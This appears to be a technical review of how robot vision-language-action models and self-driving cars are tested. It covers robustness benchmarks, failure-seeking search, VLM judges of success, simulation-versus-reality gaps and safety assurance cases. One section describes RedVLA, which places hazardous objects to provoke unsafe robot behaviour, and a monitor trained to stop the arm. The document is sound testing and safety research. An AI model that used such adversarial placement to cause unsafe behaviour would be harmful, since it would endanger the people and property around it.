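Some of these differences arise because OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the arm's wrist, which moves with the gripper. A version without it scored 95.3% on the unchanged tasks but 16.8% when the researchers moved the outside camera. When they replaced the outside camera's image with a black frame, three models with a wrist camera still completed 43% to 67% of tasks. With both images black, these models completed almost none.

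Fei and colleagues also split the layout changes into two kinds. Adding unfamiliar objects to the table made little difference to five of the models, but moving the target object caused a large drop in performance. They conclude that the models had partly memorised where the object usually stands.

A profile built one factor at a time can also be too optimistic about combinations. If a new viewpoint and image noise affected OpenVLA-OFT independently, each would leave a fixed share of its successes, and both together would leave

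97.1% × (59.7/97.1) × (76.7/97.1) = 47%.

Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on this model, with 2,000 runs per setting. The pairs consistently did worse than independence predicts.

### Passing a test by ignoring the input

Rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest average loss, but this may not mean that the models understand language well. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success rate hardly changed on the group of tasks that involve picking out different objects, and fell considerably only on the longest tasks. They then changed both the instruction and the goal, for instance from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell to nearly zero, and the robot often went for the original object.

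If a tester changes an input but the correct behaviour stays the same, a model can pass either by understanding the change or by ignoring the input. To tell which, the tester also needs cases where the correct behaviour changes.

Even so, OpenVLA-OFT does not ignore its instructions completely, since adding distracting text to them changes how it performs. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the model kept only 0.4% of its normal success rate with the distracting text, but about two thirds under some other changes of wording. Five of the other six models kept about 60% or more of their normal rate under the mildest distraction, so the weakness is not common to all such models.

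### Newer models and a wider range of faults

The scores from 2025 are out of date. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model with a success rate of 98.2% on the unchanged tasks and 87.8% on the changed ones. With a changed starting pose, it succeeds in 96.2%, whereas none of the ten models in the 2025 study got much above 50%. Changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult. A different model in *RoboSeed* (2026) fell from 96.75% on the standard tasks to 80.03% over all 10,030 changed ones, without extra training for them.

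Some improvements come from targeted training. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs that included these kinds of changes. Its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The same generator produced both the training runs and the tests, as with the retrained taxiing network, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of change.

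Chen and colleagues tested faults in more parts of the system. Their 22 disturbances include a blocked camera view, errors in the arm's reading of its own position and delayed commands. They ran each disturbance at three strengths on 40 tasks with five random seeds, or 13,200 disturbed runs per model. Including undisturbed runs, the seven models completed 93,800 runs in total. The disturbances reduced the models' success rates from 79–97% to 40–63%.

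The best of the seven, π0.5, fell from 97.0% to 62.7%. *ΔWAM* reports 85.7% for π0.5 on Fei and colleagues' tasks. The two studies may have used differently trained copies, but a "robustness score" also depends on which disturbances are tested. Ten of Chen and colleagues' 22 disturbances affect the camera image and only two affect the physical scene, so their average mostly reflects vision.

A blocked view was the most damaging disturbance, leaving the models with a third of their normal success rate on average. Motion blur left them with 46% on average, ranging from 2% for UniVLA to 69% for the least affected model. The strength of a disturbance also matters for some models. π0.5 kept 67%, 36% and 0.5% of its normal rate under mild, medium and strong motion blur, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68% at all three strengths.

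### Steering tests towards failure

Benchmarks like these run a fixed list of tests. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) instead uses earlier results to choose the next test. The robot's task is to pick up one of seven objects in a simulator, and the search varies the object, its position and its orientation. At first, the search generates a set of random scenes and runs the one that differs most from those already tested. Once the tests include at least one success and one failure, it trains a surrogate model to predict which scenes the robot will fail in. The most successful surrogate was a random forest, which averages the predictions of 150 decision trees.

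One version of the search gives each candidate scene the score

αp + (1 − α)d,

where p is the predicted probability of failure and d is the distance to the nearest tested scene, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α grows with the share of the tests already run, up to 0.85. Suppose scene A has p = 0.9 and d = 0.2, while scene B has p = 0.3 and d = 0.8. After 50 of 200 tests α is 0.25, and B wins by 0.68 to 0.38. After 150 tests α is 0.75, and A wins by 0.73 to 0.43. The search explores first and later concentrates on scenes that it expects to fail.

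A second version sorts the candidates by distance and runs the first one that the surrogate expects to fail. Kanwal and colleagues ran each method ten times on each of four models, with 200 scenes per run:

| Model | Failures, random scenes | Failures, most different scenes | Failures, best guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
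| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Choosing scenes only for their variety hardly helped, so the improvement came from the surrogate. The failures the search found also covered slightly more of the table than those from random tests. OpenVLA failed almost everywhere, so the search had little room to improve on random tests.

Kanwal and colleagues describe the result for GR00T-N1.6 as a drop in success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%. The rate fell because the search gave the robot harder scenes, not because the robot got worse. As with the truck planner, the figures in the last column therefore don't estimate how often the robot fails in use.

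The benefit is also smaller than in the driving studies. Random tests already caused a failure in more than a third of scenes, so guidance at best nearly doubled the number of failures per test. That saving would be useful on a real arm, where each attempt takes someone's time. The study covers one simple task in simulation, and it is unknown whether the surrogate would work as well with hundreds of objects and longer instructions.

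### Searching for physical hazards

A robot can complete its task and still do damage along the way. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for situations in which this happens. It adds one hazardous or fragile object to an ordinary scene, leaving the instruction unchanged and the task feasible. It first places the object where the robot is likely to encounter it, then adjusts the position over up to ten rounds according to how the robot moves. Like adaptive stress testing, it treats the robot as a black box, but it has no disturbance model for estimating how probable a scene is.

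In simulation tests of six models, the targeted unsafe behaviour occurred in between 64.9% (OpenVLA) and 95.5% (π0.5) of runs. The first placement of the object, before any adjustment, produced it in 39% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Zhang and colleagues report that their placement consistently outperformed random positions. Changing the object's orientation made little difference.

These are not accident rates either, but they measure unsafe behavior, which a success rate leaves out. π0.5 completed its task in 62.1% of these runs on average and behaved unsafely in 95.5%, so it must have done both in more than half of them. A benchmark that checks only the bowl's final position would count all of those runs as successes.

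More capable models were often less safe by this measure. OpenVLA-OFT completes 97.1% of ordinary tasks but behaved unsafely in 90.5% of its runs, while OpenVLA completes 76.5% and behaved unsafely in 64.9%. One plausible reason is that an arm that rarely reaches its target also rarely reaches objects placed nearby.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0 and π0.5 on real arms, using three tasks that the robots normally completed over 90% of the time. They ran ten trials per task, and unsafe behaviour occurred in more than 80% of trials. Ten trials are enough to show that the problem exists outside the simulator, but too few to measure its rate precisely. For example, nine unsafe trials out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to almost 100%.

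The unsafe runs also served as training data for a monitor that reads the robot model's internal signals and stops the arm when it predicts danger. The monitor reduced the unsafe rate from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks it had trained on and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new ones. It also interrupted some harmless runs, and success on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 points in the first case and 10 in the second.

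### When a model judges the result

All of these simulators can read the positions of objects, so they can score a run without using images. For real robots, researchers increasingly give a recording of the run to a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, and ask it whether the task succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which include real robots.

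Each judge's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it recognised as failures and the share of successes it recognised as successes. Guessing gives 0.50. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Judges did well when they could see the outcome from which object had moved, and badly when the outcome depended on contact. On precise assembly tasks, none scored above 0.60.

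The five judges trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, has a published accuracy of 80.6%. In a balanced sample of 60 clips from its own source, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Failures made up about 80% of its published test set, so answering "failure" every time would have nearly matched the 80.6%.

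The general-purpose judges tend to err in the other direction. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one of the strongest judges and found that it often mentioned a reason for doubt but still answered "success". In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model reports that the apple is in the bowl.

These errors change a measured failure rate in a predictable way. Let f be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge recognises and c the share of successes that it recognises. The judge will report a failure rate of

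m = fs + (1 − f)(1 − c).

A balanced accuracy of 0.77 means that s + c = 1.54. Suppose a lenient judge has s = 0.64 and c = 0.90, and a strict one has these values the other way round. For two robots with true failure rates of 10% and 40%, the judges report:

| Judge | Robot that fails 10% of the time | Robot that fails 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (s = 0.64, c = 0.90) | 15.4% | 31.6% |
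| Strict (s = 0.90, c = 0.64) | 41.4% | 57.6% |
| RoboFAC-7B (s = 1.00, c = 0.067) | 94.0% | 96.0% |

The lenient judge makes the good robot look worse and the bad robot look better. Both judges with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 shrink the true difference of 30 points to 16.2, because the formula multiplies any difference between robots by s + c − 1, which is 0.54 here. This factor is the same however a judge's errors are split between the two kinds. More runs make m more precise but don't bring it closer to f.

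A tester who knows s and c can solve the equation for f:

f = (m − (1 − c))/(s + c − 1).

For the lenient judge's 15.4%, this gives the true 10%. But if the tester believes c is 0.85 when it is really 0.90, the result is 0.8%. The tester therefore has to measure both shares on the robot and task being tested, by having people label a sample of the runs. The published average isn't enough, because Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across sources.

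Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised the best judge's average from 0.773 to 0.797. A majority vote of the three strongest judges reached 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best of them alone, but cost about three times as much.

### Simulators, learned simulators and real arms

Simulation is by far the easiest way to run many trials. Chen and colleagues ran 13,400 simulated trials per model, whereas researchers typically compare models on 20 to 30 real-world trials, according to Navasardyan and colleagues. Suppose two robots have true success rates of 70% and 80%. With 25 trials each, the standard error of the measured difference is 12 percentage points, which is larger than the true difference of 10. Detecting that difference reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level) takes about 290 trials per robot. If each trial took two minutes, including the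 reset, the comparison would take over 19 hours of continuous work.

Larger physical evaluations take many people. Navasardyan and colleagues describe RoboArena, a 2025 project in which seven institutions compared seven models over 600 episodes. The evaluators did not know which model was which. Searching for failures on real robot arms is harder still. Kanwal and colleagues consider it impractical at the scale of their study because of the cost, the work of resetting scenes and the risk of damage.

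A learned simulator is a possible middle way. It is a neural network that generates the video a robot's camera would record after each movement, so nobody has to build a 3D model of the kitchen or put the objects back between trials. Computing power, rather than laboratory time, limits the number of trials. But the network may generate impossible events, such as an object following the gripper without being held. It also outputs only images, so the tester again needs a judge.

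WorldGym, a learned simulator from 2025, uses the vision-language model GPT-4o as its judge. Navasardyan and colleagues note that WorldGym's developers measured the judge's balanced accuracy as 0.89 on recordings of one family of real robots, then applied it to generated videos. The same model averaged 0.69 across the sources in *FailBench*. Even if every generated video were physically correct, a true difference of 10 points between two robots would shrink to 7.8 points at a balanced accuracy of 0.89 and to 3.8 points at 0.69.

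## Do simulated and real failures match?

Most of the failures described so far happened in a simulator, and they are useful to an engineer only if the real vehicle would fail too. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways this gap can mislead a tester. A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not occur in reality, so engineers look for a defect the vehicle doesn't have. False confidence arises when the simulation is easier than reality and hides a real failure, so the vehicle goes on the road with the defect.

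Suppose someone could put the invented braking car through the same 1,000 encounters in both worlds:

| | Collision in reality | No collision in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in simulation | 12 | 18 |
| No collision in simulation | 8 | 962 |

Simulation and reality agree in 974 encounters, or 97.4%, but a simulator in which the car never crashed would agree with reality in 98%. The collisions are more informative. Only 12 of the 30 simulated collisions also happen in reality, and the simulator misses 8 of the 20 real ones. The overall collision rates, 3% in simulation and 2% in reality, are fairly close even though most of the simulated collisions are false alarms, so similar rates are no reason to trust a particular simulated failure.

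### Where the gap comes from

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap in driving, selected from 4,195 publications. They divide a test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensor data, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, its steering and braking, and the computer and software that control it. In a simulated test of the invented car, the fog might be too thin, the pedestrian too predictable, the brakes too strong or the computer too fast.

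Research on these parts is uneven. There are 84 studies mainly about sensor data, 51 mainly about the scenario, and only 21 mainly about steering, braking and vehicle motion. None is mainly about the vehicle's estimate of its own position, although seven include it among their targets.

Practitioners see similar problems. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that they find lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour costly or difficult to reproduce in simulation. They also say that the network itself may behave differently in the car than on a developer's machine, because engineers have to shrink it to fit the car's computer. Engineers may store its parameters with fewer digits, remove some of its connections or train a smaller network to imitate it. The companies then repeat their simulation tests, since results for the original network may not hold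 for the smaller one.

Few studies measure the gap between simulation and reality in more than one way. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues sort the main measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Of the 235 studies, 61 use at least two families, nine use at least three, and three use all four. Sensor data is the most common family, used in 107 studies, while 34 studies measure safety outcomes. Of the 103 studies that only propose a way to reduce the gap, 15 do not substantively evaluate whether it works.

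These numbers describe peer-reviewed publications since 2018. Companies may have made many more comparisons that they haven't published.

### Why realistic images don't settle the verdict

A difference between two images matters to a test only if it changes how the car drives, and that change matters only if it turns a pass into a failure or the reverse. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues argue that the effect on driving and the effect on the test result each need their own evidence. Eight of the 235 studies evaluated their method only by comparing image features or quality, which is convenient because it requires no driving.

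The invented car shows how a simulated test and a real one can give opposite verdicts even when the images are identical. At 20 m/s the car needs 38.57 m to stop. Suppose the simulated images are perfect and the detector finds the pedestrian at 39 m both in simulation and on the road. In simulation the car stops with 0.43 m to spare. If the real car's computer takes 0.05 s longer to react, which is the time between two camera frames, the car travels another metre before it brakes. It then needs 39.57 m to stop and hits the pedestrian at 2.8 m/s.

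At 14 m/s, the car needs only 21 m to stop, so poor images could cut the detection range from 60 m to 40 m without changing the verdict. At the higher speed, a delay of a twentieth of a second is enough to change the outcome.

Simulated and real images that look alike to a person can still produce different responses inside a neural network. Real recordings avoid this problem, but they don't react to the car under test. Once that car drives differently from the one that made the recording, the images no longer match what its camera would capture, so recordings can be used to test a detector but not the whole car.

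### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Running the same scenarios in simulation and in reality directly tests whether their pass or fail results match. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a Lincoln MKZ running version 3.5 of Baidu's Apollo driving software. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates partway and walks on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they hesitate. To pass, the centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 m from the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, so the car could pass with its bumper just over 0.4 m from the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead.

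The simulator contained a copy of the test site, GoMentum Station in California, built from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% violated the requirement. Fremont and colleagues picked seven cases to repeat on the track: two that failed (F), three that narrowly passed (M) and two that passed by a wide margin (S). In the track tests, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

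| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

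The car made 23 track runs. It was unsafe in five of the eight runs of cases that had failed in simulation (62.5%), and it hit the dummy in one of those five. It was safe in 14 of the 15 runs of cases that had passed in simulation (93.3%). Simulation was therefore a good guide to which tests were worth running on the track. This is valuable because about eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for around 25 runs.

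The percentages are imprecise. The 62.5% comes from eight runs of only two cases, and even if those runs were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 91%. The percentages also aren't failure rates for the scenario as a whole, because the researchers chose the cases based on their simulated outcomes.

The simulated margin was also a poor predictor of unsafe track runs. M3 was the only case that passed in simulation but had an unsafe run on the track, and its minimum distance in simulation was the second largest. A tester who looked for hidden failures only among the narrowest simulated passes would have missed it.

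Fremont and colleagues replayed the track data to see why the car had been unsafe. They attribute the collision to perception, because Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In one run Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first. This diagnosis covers only the track runs, so the car could have failed in simulation for a different reason, in which case the matching verdicts would be partly luck.

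### When the same test gives different results

M2's closest distance ranged from 3.40 to 14.38 m across five runs that should have been the same. Some of this variation came from the equipment. The platform could not start automatically when the car reached a given point, so a person started a timer when the car moved off and started the dummy when the timer ran out.

To remove such differences, Fremont and colleagues reconstructed what had happened in four of the track runs and simulated each one five more times. They compared the resulting paths by their largest deviation in position or timing, treating one metre as equal to one second. The simulated paths differed from the real one by 5 to 11 units and from each other by 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope. The simulator was deterministic,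 so the variation between simulations came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

Random variation makes even a perfect simulator look wrong some of the time. Suppose that a case fails with probability p in simulation and q in reality. One run in each world then gives different verdicts with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

A simulated run and a real run of the same case can disagree by chance, even when the simulator has the failure rate exactly right. If the case fails 50% of the time in both settings, half of all such pairs disagree. If it fails 10% of the time in both, 18% disagree. Two track runs can also disagree by chance. If cases like F1 and F2 have a true failure rate of 62.5% on the track, a second track run would have repeated a failure in the first only 62.5% of the time. To separate the reality gap from chance, a tester has to repeat each case both in simulation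 and on the track, then compare the failure rates.

### One small car in four settings

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated every case and also tried to find out which part of the simulation caused the differences. They used a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles, and ran it in four settings:

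- **Simulation.** Everything is virtual.
- **Vehicle in the loop.** The real car drives, but its software receives simulated sensor data.
- **Mixed reality.** The real car drives with its real sensors, and the computer inserts virtual objects into the sensor data.
- **Reality.** The car and the obstacles are real.

They tested two driving systems. One was an end-to-end network that steers from camera images and had trained on real images from the first room. The other was a modular system that finds obstacles with a laser-like depth sensor. On the easy track, the obstacles stood on straight sections in plain view. On the hard track, in the same room, one stood in a bend and another just after it. The second room had a different floor, track and background. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the track:

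| System and track | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard track | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, second room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard track | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
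| Depth sensor, second room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

For the camera system, simulation gave only false alarms on the hard track, probably because the network had not been trained on simulated images. In the second room, simulation gave false confidence. The real room was unfamiliar to the network, and the simulated one apparently did not reproduce whatever caused the failures. A tester therefore can't correct for this simulator by treating all its results as slightly too pessimistic or all as slightly too optimistic.

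Nothing failed on the easy track in any setting, so a tester who looked only there would have found perfect agreement. As in the table of 1,000 encounters, matching passes provide little evidence about whether failures match.

The researchers then bypassed perception in the depth-sensor system on the hard track by giving the planner the true obstacle positions. All eight runs succeeded in both simulation and the real world. Perception errors had caused the real-world failures, and these errors had not shown up in simulation because the simulated sensor data was too clean.

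The simulated car also turned differently from the real one. Its turning radius was 0.81 m (45%) too small in left turns but off by only 0.16 m in right turns. The researchers suspect that the simulated car was calibrated on right turns. Even so, giving the planner the true obstacle positions reduced the difference between the simulated and real paths on the hard track from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The control software probably compensated for much of the steering model's error, because it keeps correcting the car's course. As with the blurred images at 14 m/s, a large error in one component had little effect on the outcome.

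Mixed reality produced the same number of failures as real-world testing in every case. It also keeps some of the safety of simulation, since the car can drive into a virtual obstacle without damage. The evidence is limited, because each case had only three to eight runs. Four failures in eight runs are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The tests also used a toy-sized car indoors. A full-size car at motorway speed has different sensors and dynamics, so it would need its own comparison.

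### Asking more than one simulator

A tester without a track can at least run the same test in several simulators. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, use three. They treat a failure as a true defect in the system if it occurs in all three simulators; otherwise, they call it invalid and attribute it to the simulator.

This rule should remove many false alarms. If each simulator produced a particular false alarm in 10% of cases, independently of the others, all three would do so in only 0.1%. But simulators are seldom independent, because developers tend to leave out the same things. If all three simulators omit glare from a low sun, the car will pass in all of them and fail on the road. The rule can also discard a real failure. If only one simulator includes glare, a failure caused by glare will appear only there,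 and the rule will classify it as invalid. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues conclude that agreement between simulators doesn't imply agreement with reality.

### SimFusion

Simulators also differ in cost. A detailed one computes sensor data and physics, while a fast one may give the driving software the true positions of all obstacles and treat the car as a simple moving shape. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, use both and let a small statistical model decide which simulator runs each test. They tried it on two driving systems. Autoware Mini faced a crossing pedestrian and a car cutting in, and FrenetiX faced a lane change on a highway. The method works as follows:

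1. **Paired runs.** A set of scenarios goes through both simulators. There were 592 scenarios across the two systems, and therefore 1,184 runs.
2. **Labels.** A pair counts as "agree" if both simulators report a failure or both report a pass, and otherwise as "disagree".
3. **Agreement classifier.** A model learns to predict agreement from the scenario's parameters alone, such as the speed of the car and of the pedestrian.
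4. **Search.** An evolutionary algorithm proposes new scenarios. If the classifier's estimated probability of agreement is above 0.8, the fast simulator runs the test. If not, the detailed one does. The result guides the next round of the search.
5. **Checking.** Every failure from the fast simulator runs again in the detailed one and counts only if it recurs there.

The idea is that predicting whether two simulators agree is easier than predicting how the car will drive, which a surrogate model has to do.

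The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but nearly all of these were passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators. For one of the two systems, the published precision and recall imply that about 15% of scenarios failed in one simulator and about 26% in the other. If those failures were independent, 3.9% of scenarios would fail in both, more than twice the observed rate. Some of the scenarios came from a search, which may have collected failures specific to one simulator.

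The paper is inconsistent about which error is more common. According to its text, the fast simulator misses failures more often than it gives false alarms, but the published precision and recall imply the opposite. Those figures match the agreement rates only if the labels of the two systems are swapped. The small overlap between failures is the same either way.

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues compared SimFusion with each simulator on its own and with a surrogate-based search. That search skips the detailed simulator whenever its surrogate predicts a clear pass or a clear failure. Each method had the same computing time, and the table shows the average number of confirmed failures over six searches:

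| Scenario | Fast simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian (3 hours) | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Car cutting in (2.5 hours) | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| Highway lane change (6 hours) | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the search that used only the detailed simulator, and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate search. It also ran the detailed simulator 31% less often than the detailed-simulator search. The researchers grouped all the failures by how they came about. SimFusion found 88% to 100% of the groups, depending on the scenario, compared with 60% to 83% for the detailed simulator alone.

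The paired runs also take time, 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini. If that time is divided among six searches, the average time per failure rises from 44 to 62 seconds, which is still less than the surrogate's 99 seconds.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the classifier. When the researchers replaced it with a random choice between the two simulators, SimFusion outperformed this version by 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. They conclude that the gains come from learning where the detailed simulator is needed. But if the 22% refers to the number of failures, the random version must have found about 36 in the highway scenario, more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone. Most of the gain there would then come from mixing the simulators, with a smaller but useful part from the classifier.

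SimFusion's passes are less reliable than its failures. The researchers took a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator and ran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed for the crossing pedestrian and 16% for the highway. Missing these failures is acceptable when the goal is to find some to repair, because the search finds plenty of others, but it makes the passes poor evidence of safety.

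In all these results, a failure also counts as confirmed if it occurs in the detailed simulator, either CARLA or BeamNG.tech. Both driving systems run on real research vehicles, but the study didn't test them on those vehicles. SimFusion will therefore also find any failures that occur only in the detailed simulator faster, and count them as confirmed.

The method allows a tester to use a simulator as the quick option and a test track as the slow one, but collecting paired results from the two would be difficult. At the pace of Fremont and colleagues, 592 track runs would take about eight people 24 days, and with only one run per scenario, many labels would depend on chance.

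### Correcting a simulated failure rate with real runs

A smaller number of paired runs can still improve an estimate of the real failure rate. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point to Sim2Val, a method that uses pairs in this way through a standard statistical technique called control variates. In its simplest form, the estimate is

real rate in the pairs + (simulated rate in many runs − simulated rate in the pairs).

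Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios both in reality and in simulation, and the car fails in 12 of the real runs and 10 of the simulated ones. In 10,000 further simulated runs, it fails in 8%. The 100 paired scenarios were therefore slightly harder than usual, and the estimated real failure rate is 12% + (8% − 10%) = 10%. If the simulator always overstates or understates the failure rate by the same amount, the error cancels, because it is added once and subtracted once.

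The correction helps only if simulation and reality agree on individual failures. When failures are rare, the simple version of the correction gives a more precise estimate than real runs alone only if disagreements are rarer than real failures. The table of 1,000 encounters has 26 disagreements and 20 real collisions, so the simple version would make the estimate less precise, despite 97.4% agreement. Giving the correction a smaller weight would still help, but the tester would save only about a quarter of the real runs.

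The pairs also have to follow the operational profile, which the seven hand-picked track cases with the hesitating pedestrian do not.

### Starting from failures on the road

All these comparisons start from a scenario already in a simulator, whereas failures in service start in the real world. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but also hit her. According to Cruise's recall report to the US road-safety regulator, the software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 6 m. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car remains stationary after such a collision.

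Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary driving, real or simulated, would take that many miles on average to produce one. A search could find one sooner, but only if its runs continue after the impact. Adaptive stress testing, for example, ends a run as soon as it finds a failure. If that failure is the collision, the run can't show a dangerous manoeuvre afterwards, however accurate the simulator is.

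In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 of its driverless cars because they might drive past a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The remedy was again a software update. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further cases after Waymo had already made changes to fix the problem. A car can break this traffic rule without a collision or even a near miss. Even if a simulator reproduced the bus, the street and the car's path exactly, the test would count as a pass if its score measured only distance to other road users.

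In both cases, the defect and the remedy don't show whether the company's engineers had never simulated the situation, had simulated it with a car that behaved better than the real one, or had seen the behaviour and not scored it as a failure. The tests would need a new scenario, a better simulator or a new requirement, respectively. To tell which, an engineer has to rebuild the incident in the simulator and run the software version that was in the car at the time. If the simulated car makes the same mistake, the simulator was good enough and the scenario or the requirement was missing. If it doesn't, even over repeated runs, the incident is a case of false confidence.

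## How does probing support a claim that the system is safe enough?

A developer who wants permission to put a car on the road has to turn test results into a claim that someone else can check. In an assurance case, an argument connects the claim to the evidence and states the assumptions on which it depends. Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and the evidence at the bottom. One fragment for the invented braking car could be:

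| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On dry town roads in daylight, in light mist or clearer air, at up to 14 m/s and with software version 3.2, the car hits a pedestrian in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters. |
| Argument | The simulated collision rate is at most half the claimed rate, and the real rate is at most twice the simulated one. |
| Evidence | 6,000 random simulated encounters without a collision, and track measurements of detection range and braking. |
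| Assumptions | The simulated encounters resemble those in the town, the simulator includes every important condition, and the test software recognises every collision. |

With 6,000 runs, the zero-failure calculation gives an upper bound of 3/6,000 = 0.05% on the simulated collision rate, with 95% confidence. The rest of the 0.1% allows for differences between simulation and the road. Every run is at 14 m/s in light mist, the hardest conditions the claim covers.

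### What each kind of result can support

One collision refutes a universal claim, such as "the car always stops in mist", but it may be compatible with a limit on the collision rate. If one of the 6,000 random runs had ended in a collision, the upper bound would be 0.079%, which is still below 0.1% but uses up most of the margin. With two collisions, the bound would be 0.105%, and the evidence would no longer support the claim. The tester can't add collisions found by a search to this count, because their conditions weren't chosen at random.

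A performance boundary can justify a limit on operation, provided the limit includes a margin. At 14 m/s the car needs 21 m to stop, and its detection range in mist varies with a standard deviation of 5 m. For at most one range in 1,000 to fall below 21 m, the average range must be at least 21 + 3.09 × 5 = 36.5 m. Light mist, with an average of 40 m, meets this requirement, but fog, with an average of 30 m, does not, and the car would collide there in 2.3% of encounters. At 11 m/s the car needs only 14.1 m to stop, and its collision probability in fog falls to 0.02%.

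If an adaptive search within these limits finds no collision in 2,000 runs, the result supports only the claim in the safety case that this search, with these settings, found none. It can't be used to estimate a collision rate.

### Five doubts about the claim

Safety engineers call a reason why a claim might be false despite its evidence a defeater. One example is a driving condition missing from the simulator. Suppose that 1% of encounters happen with a low sun ahead, and that the car hits the pedestrian in 20% of these. These collisions alone produce an overall rate of 0.2%, twice the claimed limit, but a simulator that doesn't model the sun's angle would never show them. Real driving includes low sun even if nobody has thought of it, so about 1,500 real encounters with a safety driver on board would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one such failure. Crash records and outside reviewers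 may suggest the condition sooner. The developer can then repair the detector or exclude low sun from the claim, but no amount of evidence can show that the list of conditions is complete.

The disturbance model may also be wrong. With a standard deviation of 5 m, the collision probability in mist is 0.0072%. At 6 m it would be 0.077%, still within the claim, and at 6.5 m it would be 0.17%. The claim becomes false at 6.15 m. Fifty measured ranges with a standard deviation of 5 m give a 95% upper bound of 6.0 m on the true value, just below that threshold. This supports the claim only if the ranges follow a normal distribution. The failures lie nearly four standard deviations below the average, where a sample of 50 will normally contain no data, so the measurements are unlikely to show whether the assumption holds there.

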